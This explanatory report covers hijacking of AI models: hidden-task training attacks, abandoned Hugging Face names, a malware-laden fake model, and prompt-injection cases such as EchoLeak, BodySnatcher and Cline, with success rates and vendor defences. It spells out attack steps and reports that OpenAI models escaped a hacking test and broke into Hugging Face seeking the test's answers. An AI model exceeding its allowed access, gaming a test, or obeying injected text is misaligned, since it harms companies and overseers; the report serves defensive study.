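| Original task | Hidden task | Original task, clean model | Original task, hijacked model | Hidden task |
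|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Digits | 89.7% | 89.2% | 99% |
| Faces | Digits | 80.4% | 81.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 89.7% | 85.9% | 73.7% |
| Faces | CIFAR-10 | 80.4% | 84.2% | 56.8% or 58.6% |

An owner who tested only the original task would see a small drop in accuracy or even an improvement. Salem and colleagues attribute the improvement to the extra data keeping the model from fitting its original pictures too closely. Testing the model on handwritten digits wouldn't expose the hidden task either, because the hijacked models recognised only about 10% of digits that weren't disguised, no better than guessing.

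But the attacker had to supply a lot of data. The main experiments on CIFAR-10 added 40,000 disguised pictures to 50,000 genuine ones. For digits, 10,000 disguised pictures were enough, about 17% of the total. For faces, halving the number to 20,000 cut accuracy on the hidden task from 73.7% to 63.2%. A company that got even 17% of its training data from one attacker would already have a serious problem with its suppliers. The disguised pictures also had visible flaws, and the hidden task could not have more labels than the original. A workaround for that limit reduced accuracy on the hidden task to below 30%.

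The financial motive is weak too. Salem and colleagues put the attacker's saving on hosting a model at $0.11 to $2.44 an hour on Google's cloud, while stolen access to a large language model can be worth thousands of dollars an hour. The other motive they suggest, making the owner appear to run an illegal service, is more plausible, but it requires an attacker with a particular grudge or something to hide.

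### Later versions of the attack

In 2023 the same three researchers and a fourth, Si, extended the attack to models that generate or classify text. This version, called Ditto, also limits the number of hidden labels, as He, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *CAMH*, a paper for the 2025 conference of the AI society AAAI. Both versions depend on poisoned data that an owner's checks might catch.

CAMH avoids these problems by assuming that the attacker does the training. The attacker could be a contractor hired to train a company's model, or someone who publishes a free model. The attacker trains the model on both tasks and adds an extra layer that converts its output scores into answers to the hidden task. The company receives the model without that layer. Later, the attacker submits pictures with a special noise pattern added, collects the scores and runs them through the private layer.

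He and colleagues measure concealment and usefulness with two ratios:

- Camouflage Ratio = the hijacked model's accuracy on the original task ÷ a clean model's accuracy on that task
- Exploitability Ratio = the hijacked model's accuracy on the hidden task ÷ the accuracy of a model trained only for that task

In one test, a hijacked model for traffic signs also learned to read house numbers. The clean models were 92.71% accurate on signs and 95.52% accurate on numbers. The hijacked model kept 99.49% of the clean accuracy on signs (its Camouflage Ratio) and 94.21% on numbers (its Exploitability Ratio). It therefore got about 92.2% of the signs and 90% of the numbers right, so the company would have lost about half a percentage point of accuracy on signs.

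The Camouflage Ratio stayed at about 98% or higher in every test, and the Exploitability Ratio exceeded 85% in most. The Exploitability Ratio was lower, but still above 60%, when the researchers hid 43 kinds of traffic sign in a model for ten digits. A ratio can overstate how accurate a classifier is. On a collection with 100 kinds of object, the smaller of the two main models that He and colleagues tested was only 61.57% accurate when clean, so an Exploitability Ratio of 60% there would mean an accuracy of about 37%.

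Much of the effect comes from training on both tasks. When the researchers hid a house-number task in a digit model without the noise or the extra layer, the Exploitability Ratio was 92.23%. Adding both raised it to 94.67%. Both tasks had ten labels, so the test doesn't show how much the layer helps with more labels. The layer needs the model's full scores, so a service that returned only the chosen label would be much less useful to the attacker.

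*Model Hijacking Attack in Federated Learning* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies models that several organisations train together without sharing their data. Poisoned data worked badly, with about 10% accuracy on hidden digits, because honest participants' updates can dilute the attacker's. The paper's alternative leaves the model unchanged. The attacker, who is one of the participants, uses a copy of the model to calculate small changes to each picture that make the shared model give the desired label. This method reached 92.75% accuracy on the same digits.

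*SnatchML* (Ghorbel, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2024) shows how an attacker can hijack a model without taking part in its training. The paper argues that models often learn more than their task requires, and that this extra knowledge shows in their output. For example, an emotion-recognition model may respond differently to different people even though nobody trained it to tell them apart.

The attacker runs a reference photo of each person through the model, then an unknown photo, and picks the person whose reference scores are closest to the unknown photo's. Suppose a model scores faces as happy, sad and angry. Ann's reference photo gets (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), Ben's gets (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), and the unknown photo gets (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The unknown photo's scores are about 0.14 away from Ann's and 0.71 away from Ben's, so the attacker guesses Ann.

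Among 85 people whose other photos had been in the training data, the method picked the right person more than 40% of the time on the most vulnerable model, against about 1% by chance. Among 40 people who were not in the training data, it was right over 60% of the time on two of the four models and less often on the other two. The method was right close to 100% of the time for nine celebrities, but the researchers had used AI to turn the same neutral photos into pictures with different expressions, which probably made that test easier.

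SnatchML broadens the idea of hijacking to include attacks by ordinary users or even the model's owner. Ghorbel and colleagues give the example of an organisation that buys a lawful emotion-recognition system for its cameras and secretly uses it to track members of minorities. As defences, they suggest training a model to unlearn a known unwanted task, or shrinking it until it has little spare capacity.

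The evidence for all these attacks comes from experiments on standard datasets and the researchers' own models. The experiments show that an attacker can hide a second task in a model, but not that anyone has done this to a business. A lack of reported cases would be weak evidence that the attacks don't happen, because a victim might never notice one. However, the savings are small, so criminals have little reason to try.

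### How a backdoored model differs

A backdoored model gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever its input contains a trigger, such as a white square in the corner of a picture, and otherwise behaves normally. If the shop's classifier also checked returned goods for damage, a fraudster could put a white sticker on each broken item to make the classifier label it undamaged.

The shop would then get a wrong answer to its own question. In the hijacking attack that Salem and colleagues describe, the model also performs a different task correctly for the attacker, while the shop's answers stay mostly right. They treat a backdoor as a special case of this attack, in which the hidden task is to give inputs with the trigger a preset label. Ordinary data poisoning may simply aim to make the model worse at its job, which an owner is more likely to notice.

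A backdoor is probably a greater worry for most businesses than a hidden classifier, because a backdoor can change decisions about their money and customers, while the classifier mainly uses some of their computing power. Routine accuracy tests could miss both, since neither has much effect on ordinary inputs.

### Taking over an abandoned name

An attacker who can get a customer to load a different model does not need to poison the original. Hugging Face identifies each model by its publisher's name and the model's name, and programs often fetch models using only that identifier. The "AI jacking" weakness let an attacker register a publisher's old name after the publisher changed it. In 2025 Unit 42 reported a similar weakness with deleted accounts, whose names anyone could register again.

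If the original publisher deletes its account, the model disappears and programs that fetch it stop working. This at least gives the customer a warning. An attacker can then register the deleted account's name and upload another model under the old model's name, and the programs start working again, now with the attacker's model.

A customer gets no such warning if the publisher first moves its models to a new account, for instance after a merger. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so programs that use the old name keep working. If the publisher then deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the attacker's model takes priority over the redirect, and those programs load it without interruption.

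Unit 42 tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, cloud services that list Hugging Face models in their own catalogues. Both listed models whose publishers no longer existed, and Google still marked some of them as verified. The researchers registered abandoned publisher names and uploaded models containing code that connected back to their own servers. When the cloud services deployed these models, the researchers gained access to the environments that ran them. On Google's service this was a container with limited access, but on Microsoft's they had the permissions of the customer's model service, which an attacker could use as a starting point for getting further into the customer's cloud account. Unit 42 removed the code afterwards.

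The code could run because a model on Hugging Face is a folder of files that may include programs as well as weights. Unit 42 did not show that anyone had replaced a model to change its answers, though the same method would allow it. The firm also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models under names that someone else could register again.

Unit 42 told Google about the problem in February 2025, and Google now scans its catalogue every day and blocks models whose publishers have gone. These checks don't protect programs that fetch models directly from Hugging Face. Unit 42 advises developers to specify a model's exact version as well as its name, so that their programs don't load a version that was changed later. Developers can also keep checked internal copies (see the section on what customers can do), and publishers can sign their models (see the section on AI vendors).

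### A fake OpenAI model

A criminal can also invent a convincing name. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes a fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. The fake, published as "Open-OSS/privacy-filter", copied OpenAI's description almost word for word. The main difference was that its instructions told users to run a script included with the files.

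On Windows, the script installed a program that stole saved passwords, browser sessions, cryptocurrency wallets and other login data. HiddenLayer, a company that sells AI security products, told anyone who had run it to wipe the computer and replace every credential stored there, including OAuth and cloud tokens. A developer who only wanted to try a model could therefore have given thieves access to any company service whose credentials were stored on that computer.

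The page showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, and reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. HiddenLayer says these numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the page, 657 had names in one of two formats that looked automatically generated. The number of victims is unknown, but only people who ran the downloaded files could be among them. Hugging Face removed the page after HiddenLayer reported it on 7 May.

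HiddenLayer found six more pages with a nearly identical script under another account, most of them using the names of popular open-weight models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. These attacks resemble the poisoned software packages in the previous section more than the academic attacks, because the script did all the damage and the criminals did not need to train a model.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

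Checking a model's name would not help if an intruder altered the genuine files on Hugging Face. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the company's production systems, starting with a malicious dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, the applications that users host on the site. It also checked the software packages it publishes and found them clean.

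Five days later, OpenAI (2026) identified the intruder as a combination of its own models. The models had escaped from an internal test of their hacking ability, which OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards, and had broken into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. The intruder in the WorkOS case was also an agent that had escaped from a test.

Hugging Face then reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions between 9 and 13 July. According to the summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agent accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the test. It also read some technical records of search queries, but no other public models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected.

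This statement is stronger than the first because the company had since recovered some of the agent's logs from an outside machine and compared them with its own records. It is still the company's account of its own breach, and it covers only the actions the company could recover. The agent had also reached systems involved in managing Hugging Face's source code. The agent was looking for test answers, and it is unclear whether an intruder who wanted to alter popular models could have done so with the same access.

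Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs away from outside vendors. It advises other companies to have such a model ready before an incident.

### Which customers are at risk

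A customer that only calls a vendor's own model faces little risk from the attacks in this section. If the shop's assistant uses a model that the vendor trained and runs itself, an attacker can't replace that model by registering an old name on Hugging Face. The attacker would have to break into the vendor's systems or tamper with its training data. The shop can't inspect either, so it has to rely on the vendor's security.

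The risk is somewhat higher when a customer rents an open-weight model from an inference provider or a cloud catalogue, because someone else has chosen and downloaded the files. Unit 42 showed in tests on Google's and Microsoft's services that a customer could get the wrong model without visiting Hugging Face. A customer could reasonably ask the provider where its copy came from and whether it uses a fixed version.

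The best-documented danger is to customers that download models themselves. The fake Privacy Filter would work if just one employee followed its instructions, even at a company that never put the model into service. Model names in old code are also a risk, particularly if nobody has checked for years whether the publisher still exists.

Training-time attacks matter mainly to businesses that train or fine-tune models. If the shop retrains its assistant on support conversations, shoppers write part of its training data. A few malicious shoppers could hardly supply the one-sixth of the data that Salem and colleagues used for their easiest case, but an outside company that prepares the data or does the training could, as could an intruder who can alter the files. After a breach like the one at Fireworks, a customer would be wise to compare its training data with a clean copy before using the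 finished model.

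## How hijacking differs from prompt injection

Prompt injection, which depends on text that misleads a model, is the best-known way to hijack an AI service, and some researchers treat the two terms as synonyms. Most of the attackers described so far stole credentials or tampered with software, and few needed to write such text.

### Why models confuse data with instructions

In direct prompt injection, the attacker talks to the model. A shopper might tell an online shop's chat assistant that the refund limit no longer applies and that it should approve any claim. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves the text somewhere the model will read it later. The shopper could put the same text in an order's delivery notes, which the assistant would read when an employee asked about that order. The indirect form is usually the greater danger to a business, because the attacker doesn't need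 access to the assistant and the employee may never see the text.

Both forms work because the assistant's program joins the shop's standing instructions, the shopper's message and the order record into one long text, and the model predicts what should come next. NIST identifies this mixing of trusted instructions with other data as the weakness that attackers exploit. Databases prevent SQL injection by separating commands from data, but current models have no equivalent separation. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out that ordinary language is too loosely structured for a program to check the way it checks a web form.

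Developers can label the parts of the text, for example by putting markers around an outside email and telling the model never to follow instructions between them. Vendors also train models to give the owner's instructions priority. This helps, but training only makes the model more likely to follow the owner, whereas a database library enforces a rule that keeps commands separate from data. The markers are also text, so an attacker can forge them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public competition to attack AI agents and found that fake markers were among the most successful tricks against both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The most successful trick overall was fake reasoning written to look like the model's own.

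A filter can't simply block every instruction in incoming data, because instructions make up much of a company's ordinary email. A message that asks an employee to send the March invoices to the accountant may be perfectly genuine. If the employee tells an assistant to deal with the morning's email, it should probably do what the message asks. A thief could send the same sentence with a different address for the accountant, and the model might have no way to tell that the address was wrong. (The section on what AI vendors can do covers designs that limit the damage even when a model is fooled.)

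### A test for telling them apart

Prompt injection is a technique and hijacking is an outcome, so either can occur without the other. If a shopper's message gets the assistant to try to look up somebody else's order, the injection has worked on the model. But if the shop's program returns only orders that belong to the logged-in shopper, the attacker gets nothing and no hijacking has occurred. A thief who uses the shop's stolen API key, by contrast, has hijacked its model without prompt injection.

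An attack depended on prompt injection if it would have failed had the model ignored all hostile text. "Hostile text" means text that tries to give the model orders its author has no authority to give, such as instructions in a stranger's email or a new refund policy written by a shopper. It doesn't include requests sent with a stolen key or under a stolen identity. These look like the owner's own requests, so even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would carry them out.

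| Incident | Would it have failed? | What the attacker relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | No | Stolen OAuth tokens for customers' accounts |
| Context.ai and Vercel | No | A stolen token for an employee's Google account |
| Uber and Notion data at Fireworks | No | Access gained through Fireworks |
| Cursor's tampered extension | No | Secrets left in records of agents' work |
| Railway and Northflank | No | AI keys in customers' environment variables |
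| Symantec's decoy model server | In part | An apparently open server, and a jailbreak |
| LiteLLM | No | Stolen publishing credentials |
| Counterfeit Postmark connector | No | A line of code that copied every email |
| Routers that altered tool calls | No | A position between the customer and the model |
| Fake Privacy Filter model | No | A script that users ran themselves |

The operators who found Symantec's decoy needed their jailbreak to work on a real model before that model would attack other companies. If the jailbreak had failed, the model could have refused to carry out the attacks, but the operators could still have used the server for any request the model didn't refuse.

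A perfect filter for malicious prompts would not have protected any of the victims in the "No" rows. These incidents don't show that injection is rare, because they were included as examples of other routes. Injection can also be hard to notice afterwards, as a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant showed.

### EchoLeak: an email that gave Copilot orders

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's email, files and chats. Only employees can use it, but in January 2025 the security firm Aim Security found that an outsider could make it leak company data by sending one email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives the firm's own account of the attack:

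1. The attacker emails an employee. The message contains instructions for Copilot but words them as if they were for the employee, and never mentions AI. Microsoft's injection filter lets it through.
2. The email repeats the instructions under many headings, such as staff onboarding and leave of absence. Copilot searches for passages relevant to each question, so covering more topics makes it more likely to pick up the email.
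3. The employee asks Copilot about one of these topics. Copilot retrieves part of the email and adds it to the model's input, along with internal documents.
4. The model follows the instructions. It picks out the most sensitive information in its input and writes it into a web address that belongs to the attacker.
5. Copilot normally removes links to outside sites, but its filter misses a less common way of writing them.
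6. The model presents the address as the location of an image, so the employee's browser tries to load it without a click.
7. The browser accepts images only from approved sites. One of these, a Microsoft Teams service, can fetch pages from elsewhere. It contacts the attacker's server, and the stolen information arrives as part of the address.

The email also told its "recipient" never to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot didn't list it as a source. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee would have seen what looked like a broken link or image.

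EchoLeak meets the test for injection, because a model that ignored the email would never have written the address. But a better link filter or a Teams service that refused to fetch outside pages would also have stopped the attack. Willison (2025), a software developer who commented on Ravia's report, blames what he calls the "lethal trifecta": private data, hostile text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft, though an assistant that can't read outside email or private files is much less useful.

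Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim published its findings on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral's subtitle calls EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, which is true in that it worked on a product in everyday use, but Microsoft knew of no case of anyone using it against customers. "Zero-click" is also a slight exaggeration, because the employee still had to ask Copilot a question on a suitable topic.

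*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. The paper also describes ShadowLeak, a similar demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. Hidden text in an email made the agent search the user's Gmail inbox and send what it found to the attacker's site. The agent visited the site from the vendor's servers, so the customer's own browser and security software might have recorded nothing.

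### BodySnatcher: an agent that obeyed the wrong person

Companies use ServiceNow's software to manage IT requests, staff accounts and other internal work. In October 2025 Aaron Costello of AppOmni, a firm that sells protection for such software, found that an outsider who knew only an administrator's email address could take over a company's ServiceNow system. The attack used one of ServiceNow's AI agents, but it began with a flaw in the login process.

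ServiceNow had added connections that let outside AI agents communicate with its own. These connections used the same secret for every customer. Anyone with the secret could give a user's email address, and ServiceNow would treat them as that user without requiring a password or second factor.

According to AppOmni, this flaw was fairly minor by itself. An impostor could send messages to support staff in a manager's name, but the replies went to an address the impostor didn't control. The danger came from an internal workflow that could run any active AI agent the user had permission to use, even one the company had never made available in a chat channel.

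ServiceNow had also given every customer the same example agent, which could create records in any part of the system. In a demonstration, Costello posed as an administrator and asked this agent to create a new account and give it administrator rights. The agent asked for confirmation before each change. Costello couldn't see the questions, but he waited about ten seconds and sent a message telling it to proceed. He then used the ordinary password-reset page to log in to the new account.

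A model that ignored all instructions in strangers' emails and web pages would still have created the account. The request appeared to come from an administrator, and administrators are allowed to create accounts. None of the attacker's commands told the agent to disregard its rules or pretended to be anything other than a user's request, though the attack could still be called direct prompt injection because the attacker typed commands to an agent. The confirmation step failed for the same reason as the login, because ServiceNow treated the attacker as the administrator and so asked the attacker to approve the attacker's own request.

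The agent did make the flaw much worse. Costello could create an account by asking the agent in one English sentence, so he didn't have to find a separate way to do it. He also didn't need to know the new account's internal ID, which he couldn't see, because he put both tasks into one request and the agent reused the ID from the first task in the second.

ServiceNow changed the shared secret and removed the example agent within a week of Costello's report. GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the public record of the flaw, appeared on 12 January 2026. TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* reported that the flaw had a severity score of 9.3 and that nobody had seen an attacker use it. Microsoft gave EchoLeak the same score, but the two flaws needed different repairs. A better injection filter might have caught the email to Copilot, while ServiceNow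 needed to check who was giving the instructions.

### Cline: from a bug report to a stolen secret

Some attacks use injection for one step and ordinary theft for the rest. The coding tool Cline probably suffered one in February 2026. On 21 December 2025 its developers had added an AI agent to sort bug reports on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent could run commands on the machine that handled the report.

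The security researcher Adnan Khan, writing as adnanthekhan (2026), in *Clinejection*, showed where this could lead:

1. An attacker files a bug report whose title contains instructions. The title goes straight into the agent's prompt, and the agent installs the attacker's software. This worked every time Khan tried it on a copy of the project.
2. The agent's job has few permissions, but it shares a store of temporary files with the job that publishes Cline's nightly test versions. The attacker's software fills the store until GitHub deletes the genuine files, then puts tampered ones in their place.
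3. The publishing job loads the tampered files that night, and the attacker's code copies its secrets.
4. The attacker uses the secrets to publish a tampered version of Cline.

Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January and tried several more times to reach the company. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within half an hour. Cline also tried to replace its publishing secrets, but its *Post-mortem* (2026) reports that staff deleted the wrong token for the package index npm. They then checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens even though the exposed one still worked.

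On 17 February someone used that token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. That version was available for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. The damage was small because OpenClaw is a legitimate program and Cline found no other change to the package, but the attacker could have used the same access to install malware on those machines.

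The evidence that the attacker got in through the bug-report injection is good but circumstantial, though articles about the incident, including the one LWN quotes, often present this as proven. Khan found suspicious failures in the nightly publishing job between 31 January and 3 February and thought someone had tampered with the stored files, but he couldn't confirm how they got in. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* lists a series of test reports on 31 January from an account called "glthub-actions", a misspelling that looks like part of GitHub. An attacker testing injected titles might well leave such traces.

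If that account is right, the answer to the test changed partway through the attack. In January, an agent that ignored hostile titles would probably have protected the token. By 17 February, the agent had been gone for eight days, and only cancelling the token could have helped. A company that finds an injection flaw should therefore also replace every secret the agent could have reached, including those in neighbouring systems.

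Compromised software can also lead to prompt injection. An attacker who takes over a connector can use it for tool poisoning, which puts malicious instructions in a tool's description. This counts as injection because the attack would fail if the model ignored the description, even though a compromised supplier put the text there. Checking shoppers' messages would miss the attack, because the text never passes through the chat window.

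### How often injection succeeds

Published success rates range from under 1% to over 80%, largely because researchers count different things. NIST's US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published an early set of tests in January 2025. The later figures come from the competition and from Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its new models. VentureBeat reported the results for Claude Opus 4.6, and Digital Applied (2026), a marketing company's blog, reported those for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

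| Test | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, January 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one attempt | The agent completes the attacker's task | 11% for the best existing attack, 81% for the best new one |
| NIST, January 2025: the same model, five chosen tasks | The same, with up to 25 attempts | 57% with one attempt, 80% with 25 |
| Anthropic, February 2026: Opus 4.6 operating a computer screen | An attack gets through by a given attempt | 17.8% with one attempt, 78.6% with 200; 57.1% with 200 when safeguards are on |
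| Dziemian and colleagues, March 2026: 13 models | The agent takes a harmful action and, in most scenarios, its final answer hides this | 0.5% to 8.5% of all attempts |
| Anthropic, June 2026: Fable 5 and Mythos 5, coding | An attack that adapts to the model succeeds | 0.41% |

NIST tested a model using AgentDojo, a set of simulated offices, banks and travel services in which an agent comes across hidden instructions while doing a normal task. The model was one of the best at resisting known attacks, but when American and British testers wrote new attacks specifically for it, the attack success rate rose from 11% to 81%. The testers developed the attacks on one group of tasks and measured them on another, so the attacks didn't depend on the details of a single task. The attacks also worked in the other three simulated settings. A low success rate for known attacks is therefore weak evidence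 that a model is safe.

The repeated attempts show that an average can mislead. If every attempt on every task had an independent 57% chance of success, the chance of 25 failures in a row would be 0.43²⁵, less than one in a billion, and the final success rate would be almost 100%. It was only 80%, probably because the model nearly always resisted some tasks, and repeating the attack helps little on those. The five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting files and demanding a ransom. NIST singles out running a malicious program, because that task succeeded often and could open the way to many other attacks.

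The competition figures are much lower, partly because they count every failed try by 464 contestants, some of them beginners. A contestant who first succeeded on the 100th try would have a success rate of 1%. The requirement to hide the attack also lowers the figures. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model, took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts. Its answer met the other conditions in about 53% of those cases, which gives the 8.5% in the table. A business would care about the 16% as well, since stealing a file does harm whether or not the assistant mentions it.

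In other ways the contest was easier than a real attack. Contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, while a real attacker would usually have to guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit for attacks with a single message. Contestants beat Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, in 13 of 37 scenarios. The attacks that beat it worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Some of the paper's authors came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were in the contest. Contestants saw only anonymous names for the models, which makes favouritism less likely.

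The February system card is the most worrying for businesses that let an agent operate a computer screen. VentureBeat reports that the same model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, so what an agent does can matter as much as which model runs it. At 57.1% with safeguards, a patient attacker could still expect to get through more often than not. An attacker who can easily send emails can make 200 attempts, but one who needs a contract approved each time probably can't.

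Models have improved since then. Anthropic wrote in June that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an injection benchmark from Gray Swan, which hosted the competition. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, from September, as significantly more resistant than GPT-5.6 Sol. The 0.41% in coding compares with 2.09% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied. But Opus 4.6, which is older still, scored 0% on coding in February. The later test was probably harder, so figures from different cards can't be used to show a trend.

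### When "agent hijacking" means only injection

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* (2026) treats the two terms as synonyms, describing agent hijacking as "also known as indirect prompt injection". NIST's 2025 definition made hijacking one type of injection.

One advantage of the narrow meaning is that researchers can give many models the same hidden instructions and compare the results, as the competition did. Scoring a model for "hijacking" would be much harder if the term also covered stolen tokens and tampered packages, because those depend mostly on how vendors and customers run their systems. The narrow meaning also makes clear who has to improve the model. Ravia proposes an even narrower term, "LLM scope violation", for cases like EchoLeak, in which text from outside a company makes a model use data from inside it. He argues that engineers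 build better defences against a precisely named flaw.

But the narrow meaning leaves out BodySnatcher, in which an attacker gave an agent orders and it carried them out. Willing (2026), in *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow’s API and Agents*, calls that flaw "agentic hijacking", and most readers would probably agree. The narrow meaning also blurs the difference between an attempt and its result. NIST needed that difference in its own tests, where it counted an agent as hijacked only if the agent completed the attacker's task.

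The meaning of "hijacking" matters most when a business is buying an AI service. A vendor could give all its customers the same secret, as ServiceNow did, and still truthfully advertise an agent-hijacking rate below 1%. The buyer would need to ask how the vendor measured that rate, and separately how it checks who is instructing its agents and where it stores the agents' tokens.

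## What AI vendors can do

In most incidents so far, the attacker got in through a vendor that held other companies' secrets, and those companies could not inspect or repair the vendor's systems. Vendors can make stolen tokens harder to use, keep less data, protect the software they publish and restrict what a manipulated model can do. Each of these controls would have interrupted only some of the attacks.

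### Expiry and rotation

An access token that expires after an hour is of little use to a thief the next day unless the thief also has the refresh token. *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident* (Foulger, 2026), an analysis from the security company Darktrace, reports that the attackers in that case had both. They kept returning to Cloudflare's Salesforce account for almost five days. With only hour-long access tokens, they would have lost access on the first evening, while they were still looking around. But the export took three minutes, so a thief who already knew what to copy could have finished before the token expired.

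A login server can protect refresh tokens by rotation, which means replacing the token every time a program uses it. Suppose a thief copies the refresh token of the online shop's assistant and uses it first. The server gives the thief a new token and cancels the old one. When the assistant's program presents the old token, the server can detect that two parties have had copies. It can't identify which of them is the thief, so it cancels the new token too, and the shop's administrator has to approve the assistant again. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) requires either rotation or key binding for applications that can't keep a secret of their own, such as those on a user's phone.

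A busy assistant renews its access about once an hour, so refresh token rotation might have exposed the Drift thefts on the first day. But an intruder who could still read Salesloft's stored tokens could have avoided detection by copying each new access token without using the refresh token. Rotation would probably have detected nothing in the Context.ai case, because the company had shut down its product and no legitimate program was left to present the old token.

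### Binding a token to a key

Binding ties a token to a cryptographic key, so that a copy of the token is useless without the key. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, describe one standard for doing this. It uses a private key, which signs messages, and a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures. For the shop's assistant it would work like this:

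1. The assistant's program creates the two keys and stores the private one.
2. The program asks the login server for an access token and attaches a proof. This is a short signed message that contains the public key, the time, a unique number, and the web address and type of the request.
3. The login server checks the signature and issues an access token tied to that public key.
4. For each request for records, the program signs a new proof, which also contains a fingerprint of the access token.
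5. The records system checks the proof and confirms that its public key is the one tied to the token. If anything doesn't match, it refuses the request.

What a thief can do then depends on what else the thief has taken.

| What the thief has | Result |
|---|---|
| The access token | The records system refuses it |
| The token and a copied proof | The pair works only at the same address and for a short time, ideally seconds or minutes; a server that remembers used proofs refuses it |
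| The token and the private key | The thief can sign new proofs anywhere, until the token expires or someone revokes it |
| Control of the vendor's machine, with the private key in a security chip | The thief can get proofs signed while the machine is online, but can't take the key away |

An intruder who controls the machine can also sign proofs dated in the future and use them later from elsewhere. The records system can prevent this by issuing random values and requiring each proof to include a recent one.

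Mutual TLS, an older standard, makes the check when the connection opens. Normally only the server proves its identity then, but with mutual TLS the program also presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The token works only over connections that use the same certificate. Mutual TLS suits connections between two companies' servers. Fett and colleagues designed DPoP partly for programs that run in a browser, where certificates are awkward to use.

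DPoP binds refresh tokens to a key only for applications that have no credentials of their own. An AI vendor's server normally has credentials, and the login server relies on those to protect the refresh token. If the credential is a secret string stored next to the refresh tokens, a thief can take both, create a new key pair and get fresh access tokens tied to it. To prevent this, the vendor also has to use a private key to identify its server, and keep that key in hardware or in a separate service that signs messages without releasing it.

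With this arrangement, the Salesloft attackers would have had to send their requests through Salesloft's own machines. They might still have succeeded, but they would have been slower and left more traces. The benefit is clearer for Context.ai, because shutting down its environment in March would have made the copied tokens useless before anyone could use them against Vercel. But an AI vendor can't introduce binding alone, because the companies that issue and accept the tokens, Google and Salesforce in these cases, have to support it too.

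### Separating customers and storing less

The Drift attackers broke into one cloud environment and took many customers' tokens. A vendor can limit such a loss by encrypting each customer's secrets with a different key and letting each job decrypt only the secrets of the customer it runs for. An intruder in one job would then get only that customer's secrets.

AI vendors can use a separate key service to record every decryption of customers' secrets and limit how many are possible per minute. Encryption alone offers limited protection if intruders can use the vendor's own systems to decrypt the data, as they did at Vercel and Railway. Both companies encrypted their customers' environment variables, but their systems had to decrypt them to run the customers' programs. Railway's attacker spent about two and a half hours decrypting variables. Up to 100,000 workspaces were affected, and if the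 attacker went through that many, the rate was more than 600 workspaces a minute. An alarm might have interrupted this early on, although a hosting company also has legitimate bursts of decryption when it restarts many programs at once.

Fireworks' repairs suggest what protections it had lacked. According to 杨, the company removed unnecessary permissions, restricted the network paths between its systems and stopped intruders from creating new credentials. The second intrusion started on development machines, which ideally have no route to customers' data.

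Vendors can also remove secrets from agent records before storing them. This would have stopped the attack on Cursor at the third step, where the attacker found working credentials in the traces. Cursor has since added secret scanning to all its code repositories and to other internal data. *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German-language news report, says that Notion gave some affected customers a copy of their stolen chats with possible credentials marked. Notion could have run the same scan before sending the chats to Fireworks, when it would have been more useful, although it would still have missed some secrets in unusual formats.

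Vendors can delete data early, which removes secrets without having to recognise them. The traces stolen from Cursor's storage in 2026 were mostly from 2025, so deleting traces after 90 days would probably have removed most of them. However, early deletion leaves developers with less material for training and testing models.

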